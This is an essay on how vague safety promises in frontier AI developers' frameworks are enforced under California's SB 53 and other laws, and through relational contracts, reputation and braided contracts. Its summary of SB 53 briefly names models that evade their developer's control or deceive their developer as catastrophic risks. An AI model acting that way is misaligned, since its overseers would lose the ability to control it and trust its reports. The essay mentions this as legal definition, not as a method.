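# Relational contracts and the informal enforcement of vague AI safety commitments

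## Hedged safety promises and the laws that bind developers to them

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from them. Those risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, an AI system carrying out a large cyberattack without supervision, and a model escaping its developer's control. Most frameworks describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all published one.

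Developers write their own safety frameworks, and they typically promise "appropriate" measures or an "acceptable" level of risk. These are hedged commitments, meaning that their wording leaves the developer to judge what they require. While frameworks were purely voluntary, courts had no reason to interpret them. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks, so someone may now have to decide what a promise of "appropriate" measures requires.

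### From voluntary pledge to legal duty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven companies had followed by the time GovAI, an AI governance research group, published its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, the nonprofit that first proposed the idea, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nobody could sue a company that had promised a policy but not published it.

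California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and submit to annual outside audits, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, contains none of these provisions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. Instead, lawmakers required developers to write the kind of safety framework that companies were already writing. In the statute's findings, they credit the major developers with establishing frameworks voluntarily but say that not all of them report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

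Two leading developers responded by keeping two sets of promises. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic introduced a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California law, while its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. The companies evidently believe the law binds them only to the compliance documents, and not to the more ambitious promises in their older policies. A court might disagree, since the statute defines a frontier AI framework broadly enough to include those policies too.

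### What hedged wording lets a developer do

OpenAI's legal framework hedges its promises at several points. The company undertakes to implement "appropriate safety mitigations". If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable, whether the model exceeds it, and how much reduction is sufficient. The framework describes tiers of dangerous capability in some detail, and OpenAI undertakes to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. But the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects, in OpenAI's words, "a holistic judgment".

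The same document also contains exact promises. OpenAI says it will publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days, and will reassess the framework at least every 12 months. Anyone can check whether it met these deadlines. These promises concern procedure and closely track what SB 53 already requires.

Precise promises about safety itself are rarer, but xAI, the developer of Grok, made one and later replaced it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. If a model answered 25 out of 400 such questions, or 1 in 16, releasing it would break the promise, whatever xAI thought about the danger. The replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026 and has no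 numerical risk threshold. xAI now promises to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable". Under this wording, it could release the same model if it judged the risk acceptable.

That judgment might be correct, since the 25 answers may have been harmless or a separate filter might have caught them. A threshold fixed in advance can also be badly chosen, as xAI's other threshold in the 2025 version seems to have been. It required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders also can't always check whether a developer has met a precise threshold. MASK is public, but the biology and chemistry test was xAI's own, so the public would have had to trust the score xAI reported.

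Developers also have an honest reason to hedge, since they do not know what future models will require. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is immature. Anthropic (2026) admits in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk from this and a few other lapses minimal, extended the interval to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The delay was trivial, but the exact deadline made it an obvious lapse, which it would not have been under a promise to test "regularly".

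Courts would find some hedges harder to apply than others. Judges regularly apply words like "reasonable", using expert witnesses and evidence of industry practice, and they could in principle treat OpenAI's "appropriate" the same way. Google's looser wording would be harder to apply. Its framework recommends a level of security for the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of models with dangerous capabilities, but Google may also proceed if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Because the condition is Google's own assessment, Google arguably meets it by making that assessment, even if every outside expert thinks the security is poor.

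### California's SB 53

The statute (archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) places duties on two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's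 or user's control.

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to address ten subjects, among them the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The legislature did not prescribe specific commitments on any of them. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law leaves standards and methods to the company but requires it to follow whatever it has laid down. This gives a cautious legal department an incentive to keep promises vague, because a less definite promise is harder to breach.

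The law also lets developers change their promises. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It need not give notice beforehand, nobody has to accept the justification, and the new version can be less strict than the old one. A company in xAI's position could lawfully replace a numerical limit with the word "acceptable" as long as it published the change and its reasons. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, claimed that it ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", though the law still allows a developer to abandon them publicly.

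Other provisions concern disclosure to the state or the public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries that follow from a loss of control or from stolen or altered weights,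 and a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public gets an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The statute also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make them about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not make them about their compliance with their frameworks. A company could violate the first ban by misdescribing even a purely voluntary safety policy. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception is generous when the original promise was hedged. A company that promised "appropriate"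 safeguards, and sincerely and reasonably thought its safeguards appropriate, faces little risk under these bans if it says it kept its promise.

The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement and failing to comply with one's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue line, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Several violations could add up to more, though the statute has no rule for counting them.

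### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Near the end of 2026, only California's law is in effect among three similar state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert. The amendment brought it close to SB 53, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the other two, the Illinois law requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer complied with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human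 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. Repeat violations in Illinois carry fines of up to $3 million, per Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The European Union's regime covers more models than any of the state laws and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS. Its fines are also much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

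### Formal and informal enforcement

All these penalties are formal enforcement, meaning sanctions that a court or public authority imposes. Formal enforcement suits the exact promises well. If OpenAI published a change on day 45, the Attorney General would need little more than two dates to prove the violation.

In a case about "appropriate safety mitigations", by contrast, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the safeguards fell short of a standard that OpenAI itself wrote and applied. If the judge looked to industry practice, the only comparison would be a handful of companies with similarly hedged frameworks. If the judge deferred to the developer's own assessment, the state would probably win only where the company had skipped the assessment or made it in bad faith. The state could win under either approach, but the case would be slow and its outcome uncertain, and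 the fine would be negligible for a large developer.

Yet developers do sometimes act on hedged promises. In OpenAI's *AI policy window*, the company promises to "slow or stop" work on systems that pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and says it has done so before. Conscience may explain some of this, and so may informal enforcement, which means sanctions that people impose without a court. Customers can leave, researchers can resign, and journalists and rival companies can criticize, all without meeting a legal standard of proof. An engineer who knows what safeguards a new model had, and thinks they were plainly not "appropriate", can act on that opinion immediately if the engineer cares enough. Business partners have long relied on such pressure to hold one another to vague promises. But AI developers make their safety promises mostly to the public, which has no contract with them and sees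 little of what they do. This leaves open whether anyone else can hold a developer to a hedged promise if a court cannot say what the promise requires.

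## When a promise is kept without a court

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, found that businesses that sign contracts rarely use them to settle disputes. He interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. He called the study preliminary and warned of bias in the sample, since 17 of the companies made machinery and none made food, textiles or petroleum products.

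The business people Stewart Macaulay interviewed nearly always agreed on what they were buying and at what price, but they gave much less thought to what would happen if something went wrong. A buyer would send an order form with conditions in small type on the back, the seller would reply with a form whose conditions contradicted them, and clerks would file both without reading the backs. One large maker of packaging checked samples of its own orders from 1953 to 1956. The share that had produced no agreement on terms, or no contract at all, ranged from 59.5% in the best year to 75% in the worst.

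Contract law mattered even less once a deal was under way. A buyer who cancels an order breaches the contract and owes the seller its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to let customers do so. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had ever been through a trial over a contract. When a problem came up, they telephoned the other side because, as one purchasing agent explained, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business".

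*Formal Contracts without Courts* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2015) reports that a survey by Bozovic and Hadfield found much the same thing fifty years later, with one difference. Companies that depended on outside partners for innovative work wrote detailed contracts with plenty of legal advice, though they were still reluctant to go to court over them.

The manufacturers Macaulay studied had some advantages that people judging an AI developer lack. Most of their products were standardized or came with exact specifications, and buyers could test them on arrival. Macaulay noted that manufacturing seldom raises "questions of taste or judgment where people can differ in good faith". Whether a safeguard is "appropriate" is such a question. He also thought that businesses would want a detailed, enforceable contract where a default could do great damage, as when airlines buy aircraft. A default could also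 do great damage when a company releases a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The study shows that ordinary commerce can rely mostly on informal enforcement, but it is weaker evidence that AI safety commitments can.

### How people punish without a court

*Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott 2010) describes three informal sanctions. The simplest is to end the relationship. A buyer who receives bad parts can refuse to pay, cancel the rest of the order, or buy elsewhere next time. Some of Macaulay's industrial buyers sent their suppliers "report cards", and a supplier's top managers could pressure their salesmen and engineers if they saw too many D's and F's.

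A company can also lose its reputation with people who weren't part of the deal. Purchasing agents gossiped about suppliers at trade association meetings and country clubs, and a supplier with a bad name had to offer large discounts or extra services to stay in business. A buyer who will never deal with a supplier again can still do it some harm if other buyers hear the complaint.

The remaining sanction depends on people's sense of fairness. In experiments, 40% to 60% of subjects reward partners who cooperate and punish those who cheat, even when they gain nothing by it. Economists call this a taste for reciprocity. The rest mostly behave selfishly. Gilson and colleagues point out that without a taste like this, it may be irrational for anyone to bear the cost of joining a boycott.

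Reciprocity probably matters more for AI safety promises than it did for Wisconsin manufacturers. A manufacturer that dropped a bad supplier protected its own assembly line. A customer who gives up the best available model because its developer skipped a safety test bears the whole burden of switching, while the benefit, a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone. The same is true of an engineer who resigns. Some people will still switch or resign, but a sanction that relies on public spirit is less dependable than one that also saves the punisher money.

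### Observable and verifiable conduct

All three sanctions require somebody to know what happened. Conduct is observable if the people who could punish it informally can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court at acceptable cost. Suppose two companies develop a drug together and each promises its "best efforts". After a few months, each will have a good idea whether the other is slacking. Convincing a judge would take expert witnesses, thousands of documents and a lot of money, so the slacking is observable but hardly verifiable.

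The wording of a promise affects how easily a court can verify it. Gilson and colleagues compare a contract for a widget of a specified weight with a contract for a widget "in excellent condition". A court needs evidence of the weight for the first contract, but for the second it must also decide whether weight has anything to do with excellence, and what else does. It has to choose a measurable stand-in for the quality the parties had in mind, and any stand-in will be imperfect. One advantage of the vaguer wording is that the court chooses its measure after the event, when it knows more than the parties did when they signed.

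Courts can also verify some conduct that outsiders can't observe, because they can force people to hand over records. xAI's compliance with its former limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions was an example, since a court could have ordered the company to produce its true score. Whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is usually observable to its engineers but hard for a court to verify.

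*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". Such agreements can depend on results that only the parties observe. This is straightforward in a two-party deal, since the person who sees a breach can also walk away. At an AI developer, the staff see the most, while the customers, who control the revenue, see much less and may not notice a breach that is plain to the engineers.

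### When keeping a promise pays

A promise is self-enforcing if its maker prefers to keep it even when no court would step in. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this is true of a company selling to repeat customers. A company that sells at cost loses nothing when its customers leave, so it has no financial reason to avoid cheating them. They concluded that the price must be far enough above cost that a company caught cheating would lose more in future profits than it gained. On their account, customers who pay a premium for a trusted brand are partly paying for this incentive not to cheat.

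Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an employer who promises a bonus for good work. Both sides can see whether the work was good, but a court could not. An employer who refuses to pay saves the bonus today, but the worker never trusts the employer again, and from then on the two deal only on worse terms. The employer therefore pays as long as the bonus is no larger than the present value of what it would lose by falling back on those terms.

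The same comparison applies to any promise that others might punish a company for breaking. Let V and F be what the company earns per period while people trust it and after they stop, respectively. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar received one period from now. Baker and colleagues assume that both parties see the result, but outsiders often miss a breach, so let p be the chance that the people who could punish the company find out and act.

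A company that keeps its promise earns V in every later period. Those earnings are worth Vδ + Vδ² + Vδ³ and so on, which adds up to V × δ/(1−δ). A company that breaks its promise gains G at once, but with probability p it earns F instead of V in every later period. Its expected loss is therefore p × δ/(1−δ) × (V − F), and it does better by keeping the promise if

G ≤ p × δ/(1−δ) × (V − F).

Using one V and one F for the entire future is a reasonable simplification. In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) showed that the best self-enforcing agreement can often take the same form in every period. He also found that self-enforcement limits how much the parties can promise each other, a limit that comes from the right-hand side of the inequality. If the future relationship is worth $10 million, nobody should believe an unenforceable promise that would cost $20 million to keep.

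In an invented example, an AI developer earns $40 million more each quarter than it would if its customers and staff distrusted it, so V − F is $40 million. Its discount factor δ is 0.97 per quarter, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year. That makes δ/(1−δ) equal to 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3, so the developer's reputation is worth roughly $1.29 billion today. Skipping a promised safety test would let it release a model early and gain $500 million. Dividing 500 by 1,293 gives 0.387, so the developer keeps its promise only if the chance of detection is above about 39%. Adding California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would barely change that threshold.

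That figure assumes that people stay angry forever. If customers forgave the developer after two years, the loss would be worth about $280 million, less than the $500 million gain from skipping the test, so skipping it would pay even if detection were certain. Certain punishment would have to last a little over four years to outweigh the gain. Few public scandals hold customers' attention that long, though a damaged reputation among researchers might last.

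The result is just as sensitive to F. Suppose most customers distrust the developer but keep buying because its model is the best, so that V − F is only $10 million a quarter. Its good name is then worth about $323 million, which is again too little to make it keep the promise. Baker and colleagues prove a related result, that even a mediocre alternative can make a much better informal arrangement impossible, because whoever cheats can fall back on it. A developer has a very good fallback if people will buy its products whether or not they trust it.

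A larger G has the same effect. If early release were worth $1 billion instead of $500 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 77%, and above $1.29 billion even certain detection would not be enough. The gain is likely to be largest when a developer is competing hardest with its rivals, which is also when outsiders would most want the test.

The inequality leaves out conscience, so some developers may keep promises that it predicts they will break. It also treats the company as one decision-maker, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may care little about revenue four years from now. Gilson and colleagues note the same problem in ordinary business, where an employee may cheat a partner even though the employer will suffer for it later.

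Legal penalties also depend on incentives, because some official has to want to impose them. As *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* puts it, "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". A developer assessing the risk of a fine under SB 53 therefore has to estimate how much California's Attorney General would gain from bringing the case.

### Why people leave terms vague on purpose

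Careful companies often agree to vague terms, even though such terms are hard to enforce. Scott (2003), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Indefinite Agreements*, argued that parties regularly do this even where they could easily have written something precise. For example, an employer may promise a "fair" bonus when it could have named a percentage of profits. Courts refuse to enforce some of these agreements under the indefiniteness doctrine, which CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?* says applies when a supposed contract has too many gaps. Scott argued that the parties expect to enforce the deal themselves, through reciprocity and the prospect of future business, and so give up little by making it hard to enforce in court.

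Precise terms also have drawbacks. When conditions change, a rule that made sense at signing can become a bad one, and the party it favors can demand a lot in return for changing it. Some of the businesspeople Macaulay studied complained that under a detailed contract "one gets performance only to the letter". Others feared having to perform to the letter themselves, and welcomed some vagueness so that they could negotiate once they knew the circumstances. Anthropic's missed three-month testing deadline is a small example of these drawbacks in AI.

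Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, gave a different reason for vagueness. They showed that when a court can't verify some parts of a deal, it is often best to leave open other parts that it could easily verify. Suppose a company hires a consultant whose advice it can judge but can't prove in court to be bad. If the contract guarantees the consultant five projects, a court can easily enforce the guarantee, but the company has to keep paying for poor advice and loses its only means of punishing it. If the contract leaves the number of projects open, the company can respond to the first bad report by ordering no more, and the consultant knows this.

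In this example the open term gives a choice to the company, which needs protection, whereas a hedged safety commitment leaves the choice with the developer, whom others want to hold to its word. When OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, the public gains no new way to respond if the mitigations are poor. So Bernheim and Whinston's argument does not justify hedged safety promises. It would better support letting customers, insurers or evaluators withdraw from a developer on their own judgment, without having to prove a breach.

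Geis's *An Embedded Options Theory of Indefinite Contracts* explains deliberate vagueness through the theory of options, which are rights to decide later. This seems a closer fit. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards keeps the option to decide what those are once it knows more about the model. The option is valuable to the developer, and it could benefit everyone if the developer used it to adopt a stricter safeguard than anybody had thought of in advance. But the developer could equally use it to choose the cheapest safeguard it can describe as appropriate. Gilson and colleagues identify this as the usual danger of vague standards, because without an objective measure the promisor can always pick the reading that costs it least.

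For vagueness to help, then, the people relying on the promise need to see the conduct better than a court would, have some way to respond, and matter enough to the promisor to satisfy the inequality. They also need to share an understanding of what the vague words mean. Baker and colleagues avoid calling relational contracts "implicit" because the word suggests vagueness, when the parties often need to understand them clearly. Two steel companies can write "good quality" and mean nearly the same thing because customs in their industry supply the meaning. Frontier AI frameworks are too new to have many such customs. An OpenAI safety researcher and an outside critic could both sincerely apply the word "appropriate" to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, so the company could learn very little from the critic's anger about whether it had broken its word.

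Some vague promises meet these conditions better than others. A developer's safety staff may have spent years discussing what counts as an adequate test, and their employer needs them to stay. The word "appropriate" may have a fairly definite meaning between them and the company. A member of the public who reads the same word on a website doesn't have that history.

### When punishment hits the wrong company

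People who can't see a developer's conduct may try to judge it by results. Suppose one developer installs careful safeguards and a determined attacker gets around them, while another skips half its tests and nothing happens. Anyone who looks only at results will punish the careful developer and trust the careless one.

Game theorists call this problem noise. It is particularly damaging to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then answering in kind. If one party mistakes an honest error for cheating and retaliates, the other sees unprovoked aggression and retaliates in turn. The two can go on punishing each other until another mistake restores cooperation. Gilson and colleagues report that more forgiving strategies, which leave some apparent cheating unpunished, do better in these conditions. They add that forgiveness is easier when one has independent reasons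 to think the other side honest. They expect even forgiveness to fail, and the relationship to break down, when uncertainty is so high that the parties can't tell what each other's actions mean.

Forgiveness also weakens the incentive to keep promises. If onlookers excuse half the breaches they discover, they halve p. But wrongly punishing honest companies weakens the incentive too, because a company that may lose its reputation even if it keeps its promises has less reason to keep them.

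The inequality can take this into account. Let q be the chance per period that an honest company loses its reputation by mistake. Breaking the promise now raises the risk of punishment only from q to p, and the reputation at stake is worth less because it may not last. The condition becomes

G ≤ (p − q) × δ/(1 − δ(1−q)) × (V − F).

The invented developer again stands to gain $500 million from skipping a test. If it faces a 1% chance each quarter of losing its reputation through no fault of its own, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 39% to about 52%. If that quarterly chance is 5%, the right-hand side stays below $500 million even when detection is certain. The developer would then gain more by skipping the test, because it would expect to lose its reputation in about five years even if it were honest.

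Ganuza and Gomez study a customer who has to punish bad results despite knowing that some are bad luck. In their model, a producer chooses between working hard, which costs money and usually succeeds, and shirking, which costs nothing and always fails. The customer sees only whether the project succeeded. After a failure, the customer stops buying for several periods and then resumes. In equilibrium the producer always works hard, so every failure is bad luck, and the customer could work this out. But if the customer stopped punishing failures, the producer would start to shirk. Ganuza and Gomez call the trade that both sides lose during these punishments the "cost of reputation".

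This loss can be very large. Suppose, using invented numbers for their model, that hard work costs the producer $80 and earns it a profit of $20, and that the discount factor is again 0.97. If hard work succeeds nine times in ten, the customer must stop buying for ten periods after every failure. An honest producer fails once in ten projects on average, so the two would spend about half their time not trading. If hard work succeeds only eight times in ten, even the threat of never buying again would not make the producer work hard, so the customer should not hire it at all.

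AI safety is harder in one respect than this model, in which carelessness always shows. A developer that neglects safety will usually get away with it, at least for a while, because most dangerous AI systems will not cause a catastrophe in any given quarter. Results are therefore weak evidence of conduct, and the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a developer was careful. Anyone who waited for a disaster before withdrawing trust would have a very low p and would learn of the breach too late to prevent the harm.

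Better information about the work itself would help. Ganuza and Gomez add a contract that asks the producer to do small visible tasks, such as sending monthly progress reports or giving presentations. These tasks have no value in themselves, and nobody would sue over a missed one, but a producer who is working hard is more likely to do them. The customer's best policy is then to forgive a producer whose project fails after it has done all the tasks, and to permanently drop a producer who failed and also neglected them. This reduces the business that honest producers lose to bad luck while still giving producers a reason not to shirk.

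The reports help only if they are harder for a shirking developer to produce. A developer could publish a summary on time even if its tests were too easy, and readers who treated the summary as proof of care would forgive a company that had shirked. Detailed results, or access for people able to repeat the tests, would be harder to fake. Gilson and colleagues' theory of braiding addresses this problem with enforceable duties to share information, so that the parties can judge and punish breaches of their other commitments themselves.

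## Braiding: legal duties to share information, informal enforcement of the rest

Gilson and colleagues developed the theory of braiding to explain how two companies can agree to invent something together before either can describe it. Unlike a contract for steel, which can specify a grade, a quantity and a price, a contract to discover a drug can't specify which drug, how long the search will take or what the chemists should try first. A court would have little to enforce, yet companies pay lawyers to write long contracts for such projects.

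On this theory, each company takes on a legally enforceable duty to show the other what it is doing. The companies leave the rest, including how hard each works and whether the project goes ahead, to informal enforcement.

### How shared information restrains cheating

The argument starts from the claim that courts and reputation both fail to enforce agreements when uncertainty is high. Precise rules go out of date, and vague standards are especially hard for a judge to apply to work that nobody has done before. Informal enforcement is also hard, because a company can't easily tell whether a new partner's experiment failed through bad luck or because the partner had moved its best chemists to another project. Outsiders, whose opinions make up the partner's reputation, know even less.

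The next premise is that a duty to exchange information can make such conduct observable. A judge who would struggle to say whether chemists tried hard enough can still tell whether a quarterly report arrived. So the companies specify what kinds of information they will share, how often and in roughly how much detail. Each company's scientists then read what the other sends and can recognize half-hearted work that a judge would miss.

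Under a braided contract, strangers can then build trust by repeatedly watching each other work. Gilson and colleagues define trust as confidence that the partner won't exploit the relationship and can do the work. Earlier experiments and theories mostly treated it as something the parties either had or lacked when they signed. The parties may also discover that their partner is careless or incompetent, in which case they can leave before spending much more.

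Finally, this learning makes the partners hard to replace. After two years, each company knows the other's methods, staff and weaknesses, and a new partner would have to learn these from scratch. Gilson and colleagues argue that this switching cost restrains opportunism, because a company that cheats risks losing its partner.

The inequality for self-enforcing promises, in the version that allows for mistaken punishment, shows how these steps work together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could gain $30 million by secretly using its partner's discoveries, and that the relationship is new and worth only $1 million a quarter more than the next best option. With a discount factor of 0.97, a 30% chance of punishment for cheating (p) and a 5% chance per quarter of mistaken punishment (q), the expected loss from cheating is only about $3 million, so the company cheats. If regular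 reports and visits raise p to 80% and cut q to 1%, the expected loss rises to about $19 million. If the partners also learn enough about each other to make the relationship worth $2 million a quarter, the expected loss rises to about $39 million, which is more than the company would gain by cheating.

In this example, better information prevents cheating only once the switching cost has also grown. Gilson and colleagues accept that informal pressure is weak at first, and say that strangers must then rely largely on legal duties. A court can protect the exchange of information until the relationship is valuable enough to deter cheating without legal enforcement.

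The claim that switching costs discourage cheating is the most doubtful step in the argument, because the victim would also bear those costs if it left. A company that would lose years of learning by dropping its partner can't make a very convincing threat to leave, and the partner may take advantage of this. Economists call this danger hold-up. Once one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, the other can demand better terms. Braiding reduces the danger if both sides invest and learn at about the same rate, so that a break would hurt them about equally. If one side depends on the relationship much more than the other, high switching costs could make that side easier to exploit.

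Gilson and colleagues also want these costs to build up gradually. They contrast braiding with the Japanese *keiretsu*, groups in which companies hold shares in one another and commit to a long relationship before learning to work together. They suspect that early commitment suits steady improvement better than radical innovation, since a supplier that can't lose its customer has less reason to improve. An American lawyer told them about a joint venture with similar long-term commitments that became a "haven for shirkers", because employees who wanted to avoid work transferred into it from both parent companies. They admit this evidence is anecdotal.

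Toyota's relationship with Denso, its main supplier of electronics, suggests that a company also needs staff who can judge its partner's work, because access to that work is of limited use without them. The two had worked together for decades, but by the late 1980s Toyota had decided that it needed more electronics expertise of its own to monitor Denso properly.

### The Pharmacopeia agreement

The main example in Gilson and colleagues' article is a contract that Pharmacopeia, a small drug-discovery company, signed with the much larger Bristol-Myers Squibb in November 1997. The two agreed to search libraries of chemical compounds for potential drugs. Bristol-Myers would pay for the research, which would last three years and could be extended by two more if both agreed.

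Each company promised "reasonable efforts" to carry out an annual research plan, a familiar kind of hedged commitment, and neither promised to discover anything. The duties to share information were much more definite. Each company had to send quarterly reports, disclose all its inventions, open its laboratory to visitors from the other, and let the other inspect all data and research materials. This would have given a partner far more information than the summaries that SB 53 requires of AI developers.

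A research steering committee, with three members from each company, met every quarter. It approved and changed the research plans, measured progress against benchmarks and chose which compounds to pursue. Its decisions had to be unanimous. If the members couldn't agree, the question went to a senior vice president at each company, and then to the two chief executives. If the chief executives couldn't agree either, Bristol-Myers could stop funding the research and pay a termination fee.

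The unanimity rule let any skeptic on the committee delay a decision until the others produced better evidence. Escalation to a chief executive discouraged members from holding out without good reason, because few employees want to explain why they couldn't settle a technical question themselves. The procedure also gave the companies several chances to discover that an apparent breach was only a misunderstanding.

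A separate part of the contract covered what would happen if the research succeeded. Bristol-Myers received a worldwide license to develop the compounds and owed Pharmacopeia royalties on sales. If Bristol-Myers gave up on a product or didn't pursue it diligently, Pharmacopeia could end the licenses and negotiate for the rights to Bristol-Myers' related technology. Gilson and colleagues argue that without these terms, the partners would have become more secretive as the work went better, because each would have feared that the other was about to take the profits.

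The companies could have held the same meetings without writing them into a contract. To explain why they wrote them in, Gilson and colleagues imagine the chief executive of Bristol-Myers, who wants the right to withdraw but doesn't want to use it by mistake. A written procedure gives that executive reliable evidence about a dispute, and it reassures Pharmacopeia that the larger company won't leave on a whim. Gilson and colleagues concede that this is "a just-so story", a plausible reconstruction of a practice that probably developed bit by bit. They also call the agreement prototypical and not representative, meaning that it is a clear example of braiding although many braided contracts may be unlike it. The example shows that lawyers have written a contract with all the features of braiding, but not how often they do so or whether such projects go better as a result.

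### What a court should punish

Braiding requires courts to enforce some promises in a contract and leave others alone. Under low-powered enforcement, courts penalize a party only for provably refusing to follow the agreed process. In a drug-discovery contract, a company could be liable for hiding data it had promised to share, but not for lacking enthusiasm or failing to find a drug. Under high-powered enforcement, courts penalize failure to meet the substantive obligation, so a company could owe damages for not delivering what the contract was for.

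Gilson and colleagues' leading example of low-powered enforcement is *Eli Lilly v. Emisphere*, which a federal court in Indiana decided in 2006. Lilly, a large drug company, and Emisphere, a smaller one, had agreed in 1997 to research "carrier" compounds, which would let patients swallow protein drugs that the digestive system would otherwise break down. Emisphere shared its carriers and much confidential knowledge. It later complained that Lilly had begun secret research on the carriers outside the joint project in 2000, and that Lilly's staff on the joint project had passed Emisphere's information to the secret team.

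The judge found that the contract contained an implied promise not to use the shared information outside the agreed project, and that Lilly had broken it. The ruling did not require Lilly to put more effort into the collaboration or make it succeed. The judge had roughly two other options. One was to treat the dispute as a matter for patent law, which would probably have left Emisphere with nothing, since Lilly seems not to have infringed a patent. At the other extreme, the judge could have held Lilly liable for failing to produce a successful carrier, which would have been high-powered enforcement.

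A low-powered sanction can still be severe. Lilly forfeited its investment in the joint project, which was presumably worse for it than a small fine for poor results. Gilson and colleagues say that whether a sanction is low-powered depends on which obligation a court enforces, not on the remedy. But the remedy also matters to them, because they want courts to limit damages to what the other side spent in reliance on the collaboration. They would consider compensation for the profits of a successful project high-powered even if the breach concerned only the exchange of information.

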